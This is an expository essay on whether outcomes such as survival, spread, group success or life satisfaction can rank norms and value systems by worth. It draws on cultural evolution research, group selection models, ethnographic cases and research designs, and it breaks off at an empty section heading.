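# Whether measured outcomes can rank value systems by worth and not only by fitness

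## What it means to rank values by their results

A norm is a shared rule about how to behave that people follow and enforce on one another. Ranking norms by their results means picking an observable outcome, measuring it among people who live under different norms, and ordering the norms by those measurements. People often do this informally. For example, they praise thrift because thrifty families prosper, or condemn feuding because feuds kill. Doing it carefully is harder because the easiest outcomes to observe are whether a norm lasts and how far it spreads, and a cruel or wasteful norm can last for centuries and spread across a continent.

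### Norms, value systems and yardsticks

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives examples of norms ranging from rules against theft and promise-breaking to rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Few norms need a written law. People maintain them by pressuring one another, with anything from a frown or gossip to ostracism and violence.

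Definitions of norms differ between disciplines. In *Norm Dynamics*, a review of research across the social sciences, Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2024) find that these definitions share two elements, beliefs about what most people do and beliefs about what people should do. The second element separates a norm from a habit. Carrying an umbrella in the rain, for example, is a habit because most people do it but nobody scolds those who don't.

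A value system is a set of norms and ideals that a group or an agent holds together. For example, the rule of a monastic order covers prayer, property and obedience, and an ideal of holiness explains why these separate rules belong together. This bundling makes measurement harder because a useless or harmful practice can spread by travelling with a useful one. Gabora (2011), in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, calls this "hitchhiking", a term borrowed from genetics. Gabora's example is the flavouring MSG, which Gabora supposes is harmful and which spread along with the habit of eating Chinese food. Similarly, if a religion grows because its members nurse one another through epidemics, its rules about hats spread too, and both practices score equally on a count of followers.

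A yardstick is an outcome that someone chooses for ranking norms or value systems, such as surviving children per adult, followers after a century, income per head, or people's ratings of their own lives. Each yardstick needs a unit, a population and a time span, and changing only the time span can reverse a ranking. For example, a farming custom that gives the best harvests over five years may exhaust the soil over fifty.

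### How norms vary, pass on and change

Some differences in norms between places track local conditions. In 1918 the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described how Trobriand Islanders, in the western Pacific, fished their calm lagoon under loose, flexible norms and the dangerous open sea under strictly kept magical rules. Gelfand and colleagues discuss this alongside a comparison of 33 nations, in which strict norms were more common where people had lived with natural disasters, disease, crowding and invasion. Later work found the same pattern in 86 non-industrial societies. These correlations do not establish that threat produces strictness, but they fit the idea that strict rules help people coordinate in danger.

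Other norms outlast the conditions that produced them. Ploughing is heavy work that fell mostly to men, and groups whose ancestors farmed with the plough still have fewer women in paid work and in politics. Gelfand and colleagues call it a cultural mismatch when a norm that once served people well persists after the environment has changed and it no longer does. A norm may therefore be popular today because of how it served earlier generations.

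Norms pass from parents to children (vertical transmission), between people of the same generation (horizontal) and from older people other than the parents (oblique). Many learners have a conformity bias, a tendency to adopt what most people around them do, and a prestige bias, a tendency to copy people of high standing. Success is easier to see than its causes, so a learner who copies a successful person picks up useless habits along with useful ones.

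Some norms spread in this way and others decline. As Gelfand and colleagues put it, "Norms that do better tend to become more common." The standard word for doing better is "fitness," but researchers use it in three different senses, so the meaning of the claim depends on which sense is intended.

### Three senses of fitness

A norm's reproductive fitness is the number of surviving offspring its followers have. Its cultural fitness is the rate at which it gains followers by any route, including upbringing, imitation, conversion and force. Group success is how well a group that holds the norm survives, grows or replaces other groups.

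Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission*, separates selection through children from selection through learners by imagining a population of Oranges and Blues, who differ in one learned trait. In one version, Oranges have more children than Blues and pass the Orange trait on to them. In the other, Oranges and Blues have the same number of children, no child starts with either trait, and Oranges attract more learners. Oranges become more common in both versions, so an observer who only counted them could not tell which process had occurred.

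A value can also have high cultural fitness but low reproductive fitness. In the nineteenth century, the average number of children per Italian woman fell from about five to two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* recounts Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman's 1981 explanation that women adopted the small-family norm from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. If daughters had learned only from their own mothers, the large-family norm would have persisted, because a mother of five has more children to teach. In their model, women also had to be willing to adopt the new preference while it was still rare. If they had simply copied the majority, small families would not have replaced large ones. Celibacy is a more extreme case, which Ramsey and De Block's *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?* cites as a biological dead end that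 many people nevertheless adopt.

Researchers disagree about whether cultural fitness can be measured. Gabora argues that it can't be measured objectively, because ideas have no clear generations (a dead fashion can return) and because nobody can say whether the fitness of the *Mona Lisa* is the number of prints, of admirers or of people who have tried to smile like her. Ramsey and De Block reply that clear generations aren't needed, because one can compare how common a trait is at two dates, as biologists already do for species that reproduce many times over a life. That reply seems good enough for norms. One can count a norm's followers in 1900 and again in 2000, though someone still has to decide whether a person who professes the norm but breaks it is a follower.

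Group success can diverge from individual success. Gelfand and colleagues cite a model in which persistent teaching establishes norms, such as food sharing in small societies, that disadvantage the individual but benefit the group. A man who eats his neighbours' food and shares none of his own may leave more children than they do, but a band of such men starves in a bad winter that a band of sharers survives. The theory of cultural group selection explains much of human cooperation as a result of such competition between groups. Smith (2020) points out in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* that theorists who assign a fitness to a group often mean only the average fitness of its members. A group can therefore score well while some of its members do badly.

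The word "adaptive" is as ambiguous as "fit". In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) takes the claim that culture is adaptive to mean that it leads to "more survival, more babies". Other people would call a norm adaptive if it wins converts or helps a tribe win wars. The Italian small-family norm was maladaptive if we count babies, but highly adaptive if we count the people who followed it.

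### Three invented norms

Suppose norms A, B and C each start with 1,000 adult followers inside a much larger population. Each child counts half to each parent, so one surviving child per adult keeps numbers level. The growth factor is the number of followers in the next generation per current follower. It equals surviving children per adult times the share of those children who keep the norm, plus converts per adult.

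| Norm | Surviving children per adult | Share who keep the norm | Converts per adult | Growth factor | Average life satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 90% | 0 | 1.35 | 6 |
| B | 0.9 | 95% | 0.6 | 1.455 | 5 |
| C | 1.0 | 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 8 |

A ranks first on reproduction, B on transmission, and C on well-being. Well-being means how well people's lives go for them, and the example measures it by their own ratings. If the rates hold for ten generations, A will have about 20,100 followers, B about 42,500, and C the same 1,000 it started with.

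B's lead depends on converting outsiders. Its followers do not replace themselves, so without converts the original 1,000 would shrink to about 210 over the ten generations. B needs just under 0.5 converts per adult to grow as fast as A, and once outsiders run short, A grows faster.

The figures don't show which norm best helps a group succeed. If each norm belonged to a separate people, B's people would be growing fastest. But if C's people kept shared granaries and a famine struck, theirs might be the only society to survive.

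Selection among these norms lowers average well-being, even though none of them becomes any worse to live under. Nettle analyses cultural change with the Price equation, an accounting identity that splits the change in the average of any trait into two parts:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is the trait, w is fitness, w̄ is average fitness, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the part due to selection, and is negative when high values of the trait go with low fitness. The last term is a fitness-weighted average of how much the trait changes as it passes from one person to another.

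Let z be life satisfaction and w the growth factor, and assume that satisfaction under each norm stays constant, so that the last term is zero. Average satisfaction across the three norms, which begin with equal numbers of followers, starts at 6.33. Dividing the covariance, −0.241, by average fitness, 1.268, gives a change of −0.19, so the average after one generation is 6.14. After ten generations it is 5.36. The average falls because far more people live under B, even though satisfaction under B hasn't changed.

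Real norms change as people learn them, so popularity is poor evidence even of fitness. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five singers of the previous generation. Songs grew simpler in all three versions of the simulation. In one, singers of simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners picked their teachers at random and smoothed out the difficult passages. In the third, singers of elaborate songs had the prestige and attracted the most learners, but the learners forgot more than this preference could offset. In the same way, a demanding moral rule that everyone admires could grow simpler because nobody manages to pass it on in full.

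### The dilemma

Anyone who wants to rank A, B and C has to choose which outcome to measure. Ranking them by survival or spread shows only how successful each has been. Using any other outcome requires someone to have valued it already, so the ranking may seem circular.

Evolutionary theorists have their own reasons to worry about relying on a record of success alone. Ramsey and De Block quote the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who complained that if we call the opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth a powerful meme (a unit of culture that people copy) only because they are common, "we have achieved no insight". Wilson wanted a definition of cultural fitness that did not depend on what had already spread. If theorists had one and could predict that B would grow fastest because its followers are good at recruiting, their ranking would be informative, but only about recruiting.

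Ranking by life satisfaction avoids that objection but raises another. A's followers may believe that the purpose of life is to raise children, and that contentment is a poor guide to whether someone has lived well. B's followers may care most about bringing other people to the truth. Perhaps only C's followers would have chosen life satisfaction, the measure on which C ranks first. Gabora makes a similar point about ideas in general, noting that the idea for a new pesticide has a different value for its inventor, the farmer who uses it, and the child who plays in the sprayed trees.

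People who agree to rank value systems by satisfaction still have to choose between the average and the total, and more measurement can't settle that choice. C has the highest average, but A has the highest total across all followers after one generation, at 8.1 points per original adult, compared with 8.0 for C and about 7.3 for B.

This is less damaging than outright circularity, because choosing life satisfaction as the yardstick does not guarantee that C's followers will average 8. But the resulting ranking is conditional, since C is best only if average satisfaction is what matters. That condition is a minor problem if the followers of all the rival norms accept it, but a serious one if accepting it already means siding with one of those norms. The dilemma therefore depends on whether some yardstick other than success is accepted by all sides, or can be justified without relying on the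 norms being judged.

### Prevailing, benefiting and being good

Arguments about results often slide between three questions: which values will prevail, which benefit their holders, and which are good.

Growth factors are the right sort of evidence for forecasting which values will prevail. The code of Hammurabi, who became king of Babylon in 1792 BC, punished robbery with death and cut off the hands of a son who struck his father. According to Gelfand and colleagues, it influenced codes of conduct in the surrounding region for well over a millennium. That persistence is impressive, but it doesn't justify cutting off hands.

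A norm can also last without benefiting its holders. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) reviews mathematical models in which norms can improve the well-being of individuals and groups, but in which harmful norms can also persist under some conditions. The causes include conformity; preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want to fit in or avoid criticism; and pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others believe. For example, a village could keep holding ruinous wedding feasts that every family privately dislikes, because each family thinks the others value them. Finding out whether a norm benefits its holders requires evidence about their lives, which a count of followers does not provide.

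Whether a norm is morally good is a separate question from whether it lasts or spreads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes two senses of the word "morality". In the empirical sense, it refers to things scientists can observe and explain, such as the judgements people make and the guilt they feel. In the normative sense, it refers to how people ought to live, which may differ from every code that any society has followed. Normative conclusions do not follow from empirical facts alone, a difficulty philosophers call the gap between "is" and "ought".

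Showing that a value benefits the people who hold it also doesn't establish its moral worth, because this leaves out everyone else. Avidit Acharya and colleagues, whose work Gelfand and colleagues summarise, found that white residents of southern US counties that had more enslaved people in 1860 are more likely today to express racial resentment and oppose affirmative action. They trace this to racist norms that arose after abolition in an attempt to keep control of Black people. These norms have lasted for generations and may well have served many of the white people who held them. A survey of those white people's satisfaction would have missed the effects on the Black people whom the norms were meant to control.

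## Whether competition between groups selects norms that benefit their members

Competition between groups might make the norms that spread more likely to benefit the people who hold them. If groups whose rules serve their members well grow, attract newcomers and outlast their rivals, then the norms still in force after a few thousand years should mostly be good for the people who live under them. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this idea to defend inherited rules, and the theory of cultural group selection describes how it could work, with norms becoming more or less common because the groups that hold them fare differently. How strongly a norm's survival indicates that it is beneficial depends on how groups win and how often norms spread or persist for other reasons.

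### Selection between groups and within them

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, with 80 cooperators in the first and 20 in the second. Each person's fitness is 10 plus 5 times the share of cooperators in their group, minus 1 if they cooperate. Fitness can mean surviving children or new followers, as long as cooperators pass on cooperating and everyone else passes on not cooperating.

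A cooperator adds 0.05 to the fitness of each of the group's 100 members, a total of 5, but loses 1 and gets back only 0.05. Each person therefore does better by not cooperating, even though average fitness would be 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if nobody did.

| | Cooperators' fitness | Others' fitness | Average fitness | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 13 | 14 | 13.2 | 80% | 78.8% |
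| Second group | 10 | 11 | 10.8 | 20% | 18.5% |
| Both together | 12.4 | 11.6 | 12 | 50% | 51.7% |

Cooperators lose ground inside both groups, yet their overall share rises, because the group with more of them grows faster. The Price equation gives the size of each effect. If the groups are equally large and the trait doesn't change as people pass it on, the selection term splits in two:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(W, Z) + E[cov_g(w, z)]

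Here z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else, w is a person's fitness, and Z and W are a group's averages of z and w. The between-group term, cov(W, Z), is positive when groups with more cooperators have higher average fitness. The within-group term, E[cov_g(w, z)], is the covariance between cooperating and fitness inside each group, averaged across groups. It is negative when cooperators have lower fitness than others in their group.

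The first group's share of cooperators is 0.3 above the overall share, and its average fitness is 1.2 above the overall average of 12. The second group is below both overall figures by the same amounts. The between-group covariance is therefore 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, and dividing by 12 gives a gain of 0.030 in the cooperators' share. The covariance inside each group is −1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16, and dividing by 12 gives a loss of 0.013. The net gain of 0.017 takes cooperators from 50% to 51.7%.

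The gain doesn't last if the two groups keep growing side by side. Cooperators peak at 59% of the total after eight generations, when five people in six belong to the first group and the cooperators' share of that group is still falling. Their share of the total then declines towards zero. Competition between groups can sustain cooperation only if something keeps the groups different or stops the cooperators' share from falling within them.

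### Growth by plunder

Every figure in the table stays the same if raiders replace the cooperators. In this version, everyone starts with a fitness of 12.5, each raider loses 1 through wounds and time away from the herds, and the group with 80 raiders takes 1.5 per head from the group with 20. The between-group term is again +0.030, the within-group term is again −0.013, and raiders rise from 50% to 51.7%.

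The two cases differ only in what would happen if every group adopted the norm. Universal cooperation would give everyone 14. If everyone raided, the groups would be evenly matched and neither would gain from the other, so everyone would have 11.5, compared with 12.5 if nobody raided.

A positive between-group term therefore can't show whether a norm spread by making its followers more productive or by helping them take from outsiders, as the Nuer of South Sudan did when they expanded into their neighbours' land. This limitation is serious because the clearest historical cases of one group's norms replacing another's involve force. Smith doubts much of cultural group selection but accepts as beyond dispute that larger, better organised groups have repeatedly displaced smaller ones, citing the spread of farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the rise of nation states. In the Americas,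 one set of institutions replaced many others, but this isn't evidence that the change benefited the people who already lived there.

### How culture keeps groups different

Many biologists doubt that competition between groups did much to shape human genes. People move and marry across group lines, which steadily makes neighbouring groups more alike genetically. But norms can survive migration, because newcomers often adopt local ways and may be punished if they don't.

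Researchers measure the difference between groups with a statistic called F_ST, the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups have the same mix of people, and 1 if each group is uniform and differs from the other. The groups with 80 and 20 cooperators have an F_ST of 0.36. In that example, cooperation spreads only if F_ST times the total benefit of a cooperative act exceeds what the cooperator gives up. If the benefit is 5 and the cooperator gives up 1, F_ST has to be above 0.2. This is a version of Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives, with F_ST in place of relatedness.

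In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared how much of the variation in genes, and in the attitudes and beliefs reported in the World Values Survey, lies between neighbouring countries (a measure called F_ST). Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* quotes their conclusion that there is "much greater scope for multilevel selection on human culture than on human genes." Later measurements support this. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, cite an analysis of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002. At that level, a cooperative act would have to benefit the group 500 times as much as it harmed the cooperator for genetic selection between groups to favour it.

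For norms, Handley and Mathew found F_ST values between 0.087 and 0.215 when they compared four ethnic groups of herders in northern Kenya, so a benefit of roughly 5 to 11 times the cost would be enough for competition between these groups to favour a norm. Between clans of the same ethnic group, and between territorial sections of the Turkana, F_ST was at most 0.058, which would require a benefit of at least 17 times the cost. Competition should therefore favour norms that help the whole ethnic group more readily than norms that help only the clan. These figures show that selection between groups could act on norms, but not whether it has done so.

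Conformity can turn small differences between groups into large ones. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, give the example of one group with 40% cooperators and another with 60%. If people copy the majority, the first group moves towards no cooperation and the second towards full cooperation. In their simulations, agents faced punishment for selfishness, but half of all actions went unobserved. Adding some agents who followed the majority even when this left them worse off raised cooperation, and the effect was strongest when these conformists made up about 10% of the population. Groups with many conformists tended to become either extremely cooperative or extremely selfish.

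Punishment can also sustain harmful norms. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed the theory of cultural group selection, wrote in 2009 that if everyone punishes people who fail to do X, individuals will be better off doing X, "whether X benefits the group or is socially destructive." On their theory, pressures within a group protect good and bad norms alike, and competition with other groups selects among them.

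Richerson, Boyd and colleagues made the case for the theory in 2016 by asking five questions. They asked whether people inherit culture in a way that allows it to evolve, whether norms are part of that inheritance, and whether large groups differ enough for selection to act on them. They also asked whether groups win or lose because of their cultures, and whether human cooperation has features that selection between groups explains best. They answered yes to all five, but conceded that there were "too few quantitative studies" to support more than a qualitative judgement.

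Supporters of the theory say a successful group's norms can spread when the group destroys or outgrows its rivals, when less successful groups copy it, or when outsiders move in and adopt its ways. Copying and migration are stronger evidence than conquest that the norms benefit members, because people who copy a neighbouring town's rules or move there have presumably seen something they want, while the survivors of a conquered village had no such choice.

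### Evidence from villages, herders and firms

Norms spread slowly when groups replace one another through conquest and collapse. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of how often local groups in New Guinea died out to estimate that a single helpful norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years, or some 20 to 40 generations, to spread this way. That leaves ample time for a cultural mismatch to develop. In models, norms can spread much faster through copying and migration, but it's unclear how much these processes have shaped real norms.

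Handley and Mathew tested a different prediction, that if groups compete as cultural units, norms should require people to help strangers who share their culture, and this duty should weaken as cultural difference grows. They asked 759 Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herders whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, and calculated F_ST from the answers. The herders also judged 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger, such as by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Depending on the participant, the stranger came from the character's own clan, another clan or a different ethnic group.

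Herders were less likely to endorse helping strangers from culturally distant groups. Raising F_ST, the measure of cultural difference, from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would endorse the cooperative act. Geographic distance had no significant effect, but this result is shaky because distance and cultural difference were so highly correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best and were the least correlated with distance (0.63).

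The Rendille, a small and militarily weak people, didn't fit the pattern. They endorsed cooperation with the powerful Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, even though the other clan was culturally closer to them. Handley and Mathew suggest that deliberation among elders may have produced this norm. If so, at least one important norm of cooperation in their sample came from diplomacy.

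Among the same herders, a group's success can differ greatly from its members' good. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding accounts for half of all deaths among adult men. The herders know this, and their elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet the prevailing norms encourage raids on other ethnic groups while deterring raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. Warriors who show cowardice risk beatings and fines from men of their own age group.

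Handley and Mathew take this as evidence that groups, and not just individuals, have shaped the norms, because people making rules only for their own benefit would have had good reason to stop raiding one another. That's a strong argument for group selection, but it counts against the hope that group selection produces good norms. If it's right, competition has given the Turkana peace across a large territory and deadly conflict at its edges. As in the example of the raiders, each people may need its raiding norm because its neighbours have one, though all of them might live longer if none of them did.

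Competition between firms is less violent than competition between tribes, and it offers a quicker test because firms fail far more often. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele examined whether this competition makes workers more trusting. As a stand-in for cooperative norms, they used a survey question about whether people can generally be trusted. Among 614 American workers surveyed in 2004, trust was more common in industries where the 50 largest firms made a smaller share of sales. Where that share was 10 percentage points lower, the proportion of workers who trusted others was about 2 points higher.

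Trusting people might prefer to work in competitive industries, so Francois and colleagues also looked at what happened when American states opened their banking markets, at different dates from the mid-1970s onwards. Easier credit led more firms to open and more to close. Trust had shown no upward trend before the reforms and began to rise about four years after them. The researchers' preferred estimate was that trust rose by 1.6 percentage points for each year after a reform. German workers also became more trusting when their industries became more competitive, as did participants in a French laboratory when the researchers made groups compete.

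These results are good evidence that competition between groups can raise trust within a few years, but weaker evidence that it does so by eliminating firms with worse norms. Colleagues may cooperate more when their firm is in danger, and people who see this may become more trusting even if no firm closes.

Laboratory experiments show how fast such a response can be. In a public goods game, each player receives some money and can put part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns most by keeping the money. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes an experiment in which competition between groups sharply raised contributions and also increased average earnings. Allowing players to punish one another usually lowers earnings, because punishment costs more than the extra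 cooperation brings in.

Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, removed the lowest-earning groups from the game, and the threat of removal led to very high contributions. Competition within a group can instead make people less trustworthy. In Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, acquaintances played a game in which one player entrusts money to another. Players competing with members of their own group were less trustworthy than those competing with another group or not competing at all.

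Firms and laboratory groups also compete under rules that tribes at war do not have. A firm can't lawfully destroy a rival's factory or take its stock, and a player in a public goods game can't take another group's contributions. Under such rules a group wins mainly by being more productive, as in the example of the cooperators, whereas a group of herders can win by taking cattle and pasture. Whether competition selects norms that benefit people therefore seems to depend heavily on what winners can do to losers.

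### Rules that people make for themselves

Researchers disagree about how much of human cooperation needs a group-level explanation. Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, describes one camp that emphasises competition between groups and another that explains cooperation through individuals' decisions.

One of the second camp's best examples is the fishing village of Alanya, in Turkey, where fishers were depleting their stocks in the 1970s. After about a decade of trial and error, they settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheats easy to catch. Smith, who takes the case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, argues that self-interest was enough to produce the new rules. No rival village was threatening Alanya, and the fishers were not copying a more successful neighbour. Groundwater users in California also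 developed rules for sustainable use without group competition, though surrounding districts later borrowed them.

Smith also finds little support for the psychological habits on which much of the theory depends. When players in economic games can copy one another, they tend to copy the highest earners rather than the majority. The highest earners are often the most selfish players, so cooperation falls. Players do punish cheats, but experiments that separate possible motives suggest they do it to get better treatment for themselves later. Stated norms can also differ from behaviour. Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters, who have better marriage prospects because the community is poorer than its neighbours.

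If punishment could stabilise any norm, morality should also vary more than it does. Smith cites a survey of 60 societies in which the same kinds of behaviour, including helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and being brave, counted as moral everywhere. The survey doesn't rule out group selection, which could have favoured the same few norms in many places. Smith accepts that when groups do compete, those with more cooperative institutions will tend to prosper, whether the institutions arose by chance or by design.

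In his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*, Steven Pinker objects that groups don't copy themselves as genes do, and that a group which theorists call successful has often just become larger or more powerful. He adds that people design many customs deliberately, which leaves little for blind selection to explain. Supporters can reply that the theory needs only norms that last, differ between groups and affect how those groups fare, not groups that reproduce or norms that arise by accident. That seems right as a defence of the process, but Pinker's complaint about "success" still holds, since a group can grow more powerful without its members living any better.

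The most developed alternative is Singh's (2025) theory of subjective selection, set out in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*. In this theory, people invent practices, keep those that seem to achieve their goals, and pass them on. A spear that kills deer spreads this way, and so does a ritual that only appears to cure the sick. Researchers who coded 47 cultures found shamans in more than 90% of them, although most of the evidence concerns whether clients believe shamans help, not whether they do. Handwashing brings large benefits, but people have often failed to adopt it because those benefits are delayed and hard to notice. If Singh is right, a practice's persistence is evidence that people found it convincing, which is weaker than evidence that it worked.

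The two theories offer different explanations for belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. In the group selection account, the belief spread because groups that held it cooperated better. Singh argues instead that people promote the belief because they expect it to make others behave, whether or not it does. As evidence, Singh cites findings that people with less trust in others are more likely to endorse such beliefs, and that some people use them for selfish ends.

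Singh expects apparent and real benefits to match more closely in social institutions such as courts and clans, since people can often see whether a procedure has restored peace. But a procedure may achieve only the goal that people had in mind. In northern Somalia, groups of up to several thousand members shared the cost of compensation after a killing. The payment ended the immediate enmity between the lineages, but each member's share was so small that it often did little to deter the next killing.

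Deliberate design and group competition can also work together, as they did in American prisons. In 1957, young Mexican American inmates at a California institution formed a gang to defend themselves, with exclusive and lifelong membership. It became strong enough to rob inmates who belonged to no gang, so other inmates formed similar gangs. The founders had chosen their norms deliberately, and competition spread similar norms through the prison system. Each gang protected its members, in good part against other gangs.

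In July 2026 the journal that had published the article printed 27 commentaries on it. In one, the commentators argue that subjective selection may describe how group selection works and isn't a replacement for it. They also see a risk of circularity, because explaining a practice by its usefulness is uninformative if the only evidence of its usefulness is that people kept it. In the article, Singh answers the charge of circularity by proposing tests. For example, changing how effective a practice seems should change how much people rely on it, even if its real effect stays the same.

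Another commentary raises a problem that matters more for ranking norms. Norms influence which goals people pursue and which methods they consider acceptable. A girl raised under a norm of obedience may judge it useful because it led her to want what it provides. Even if she is right that the norm serves her goals, her judgement would then not be independent evidence in its favour.

### Who has the power to set the rules

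A norm that helps some members of a group may harm others. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that theorists of cultural evolution wrongly picture people as choosing their moral norms, when other people originally forced those norms on them. Earlier critics of the theory made a similar point about rulers, who can impose a practice on a whole population regardless of what its members would have copied.

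Cofnas draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm to argue that majority coalitions controlled human bands from at least the early Middle Palaeolithic and deliberately steered their norms towards the common good. More generally, Cofnas holds that a society's prevailing norms depend largely on the balance of power among its factions. If so, whether a norm's age counts for or against it would depend on who was in charge. For example, a meat-sharing rule that most of a band enforced against a few bullies probably benefited most of the band, while a rule requiring people to prostrate themselves before the king probably benefited the king.

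Cofnas notes that norms that frustrate many people's desires are less stable because they provoke resistance. But that resistance can fail for a very long time. Pinker observes that the first complex states, which supporters of group selection often cite as triumphs of cooperation, relied on slavery and savage punishment.

Such a state can still win against its rivals. Suppose the group with an average fitness of 13.2 consists of 20 masters with a fitness of 26 and 80 serfs with a fitness of 10. It will outgrow the group that averages 10.8 just as before, and the between-group term will be the same, although four fifths of its members are worse off than the average member of the losing group.

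### Why a worse convention can outlast a better one

A norm that serves everybody poorly can also persist without a ruler to impose it. Suppose two neighbouring farmers can each maintain a shared canal or rely on rain. If both maintain the canal, each earns 4. A farmer who relies on rain earns 3 whatever the neighbour does, and a farmer who maintains the canal alone earns nothing.

| A farmer's earnings | Neighbour chooses A | Neighbour chooses B |
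|---|---|---|
| Farmer chooses A | 4 | 0 |
| Farmer chooses B | 3 | 3 |

Every farmer would prefer that they all maintain the canal. But when they all rely on rain, a farmer who starts digging alone lowers their own payoff from 3 to 0, so nobody starts. The worse convention can last even if no farmer is stupid, conformist or afraid of punishment.

When a farmer may meet any other member of the village, maintaining the canal yields, on average, 4 times the share of farmers who also maintain it, while relying on rain always yields 3. Maintaining the canal is therefore the better choice only if more than three quarters of the village do it. This makes the canal convention fragile, even though it is the better one. If slightly more than a quarter of the farmers in a canal village stop maintaining it, the rest do better to stop too. In a village that relies on rain, more than three quarters of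 the farmers would have to switch to the canal together before the others gained by joining them.

Random mistakes turn this difference into a strong bias. Suppose a village has 20 farmers. Each season, every farmer intends to make the choice that would have done better against last season's mix, but has a 10% chance of mistakenly doing the opposite. A canal village collapses when at least 6 farmers make this mistake in the same season, which happens about once in 89 seasons. A rain village changes over when at least 16 farmers make it, which happens about once in 3 trillion seasons.

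In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young proved general results of this kind, as did Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob. In a two-player game like this one, when mistakes are rare, a population spends nearly all its time in the long run on the safer convention, even if the other convention would leave everyone better off. But the long run may be too long to matter. In a village of 200 with the same rate of mistakes, more than 50 farmers would have to err at once to end the canal convention, so either convention could last longer than any actual village. An observer would then learn more about how the village began than about which convention was better for it.

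Competition between villages could help. Canal villages earn a third more, so they may grow faster or attract settlers, and a rain village that copies the whole arrangement at once avoids the losses that stop any one farmer from changing alone. But this works only if copying creates canal villages at least as fast as mistakes destroy them. The farmers could also work out a new arrangement among themselves, as the fishers of Alanya did. If all 20 farmers agreed to start digging on the same day, and trusted one another to turn up, they would not have to wait for a more successful village to replace them.

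## How researchers measure what a norm does for people and groups

Canal villages might be richer than rain villages because of their canals or because they started with better soil. They might also have dug the canals after they became rich. To know what the canal norm did for these villages, a researcher would have to compare how they fared with how they would have fared without it, which nobody can observe. Every research design therefore needs a substitute for that observation, and much of the disagreement over what norms do is about whether the substitute was a good one.

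### Research designs

The simplest design follows groups over time. Suppose harvests rise from 10 sacks per farmer to 14 in villages that adopt the canal norm, and from 10 to 12 in villages that don't. Harvests would probably have risen by about 2 sacks anyway, so a researcher would attribute the other 2 to the norm. This assumes that nothing else changed in only one set of villages. If a new road also reached the canal villages, the estimate would wrongly include its benefits. Francois and colleagues used this design to compare trust in American states before and after banking reforms.

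A cross-country regression estimates how an outcome, such as the murder rate, differs between countries that differ in a norm but are alike in other measured respects, such as income and population density. Researchers call these other measures controls. Regressions can cover most of the world, but they can't adjust for anything the researcher left out or couldn't measure, such as how honestly the police record crimes.

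Researchers also study the descendants of migrants, who carry norms from different countries into a common setting. The grandchildren of Italian and Swedish immigrants to the United States live under the same laws and in the same economy. If they differ in the way that Italians and Swedes do, their families probably passed the difference on. Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, cite a finding by Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli that whether women from immigrant families in America do paid work depends partly on where their mothers came from. This approach separates a norm from the old country's institutions, but emigrants may not have been typical of the people they left behind.

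In a natural experiment, an event outside people's control changes a norm in some places more than in others. Wantchekon and Nunn (2010), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, matched modern surveys with records of slave shipments by ethnic group. They found that people whose ancestors suffered heavy raids are less trusting today, and they attribute most of this to people's norms, beliefs and values. Zanella (2025), in a replication study with the same title, got identical results from the original survey but could not reproduce some of the central findings in later ones. This is a reason for doubt, because an effect that has supposedly lasted for more than a century shouldn't fade within a few years. Even if the effect is real, it concerns where mistrust came from, and another study would have to measure what mistrust does to people's lives.

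In a field experiment, the researcher decides at random who experiences a change. In the villages where every family privately dislikes the ruinous wedding feasts, a researcher could survey the families, announce the results in a randomly chosen half of the villages, and compare the families' debts in the two halves a few years later. Random choice makes the two halves alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Researchers have used such experiments to test films that question female genital cutting, but they can't assign a country its religion or its marriage system. Few experiments last long enough to show how a norm affects the next generation.

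### Costly rules and the lifespan of communes

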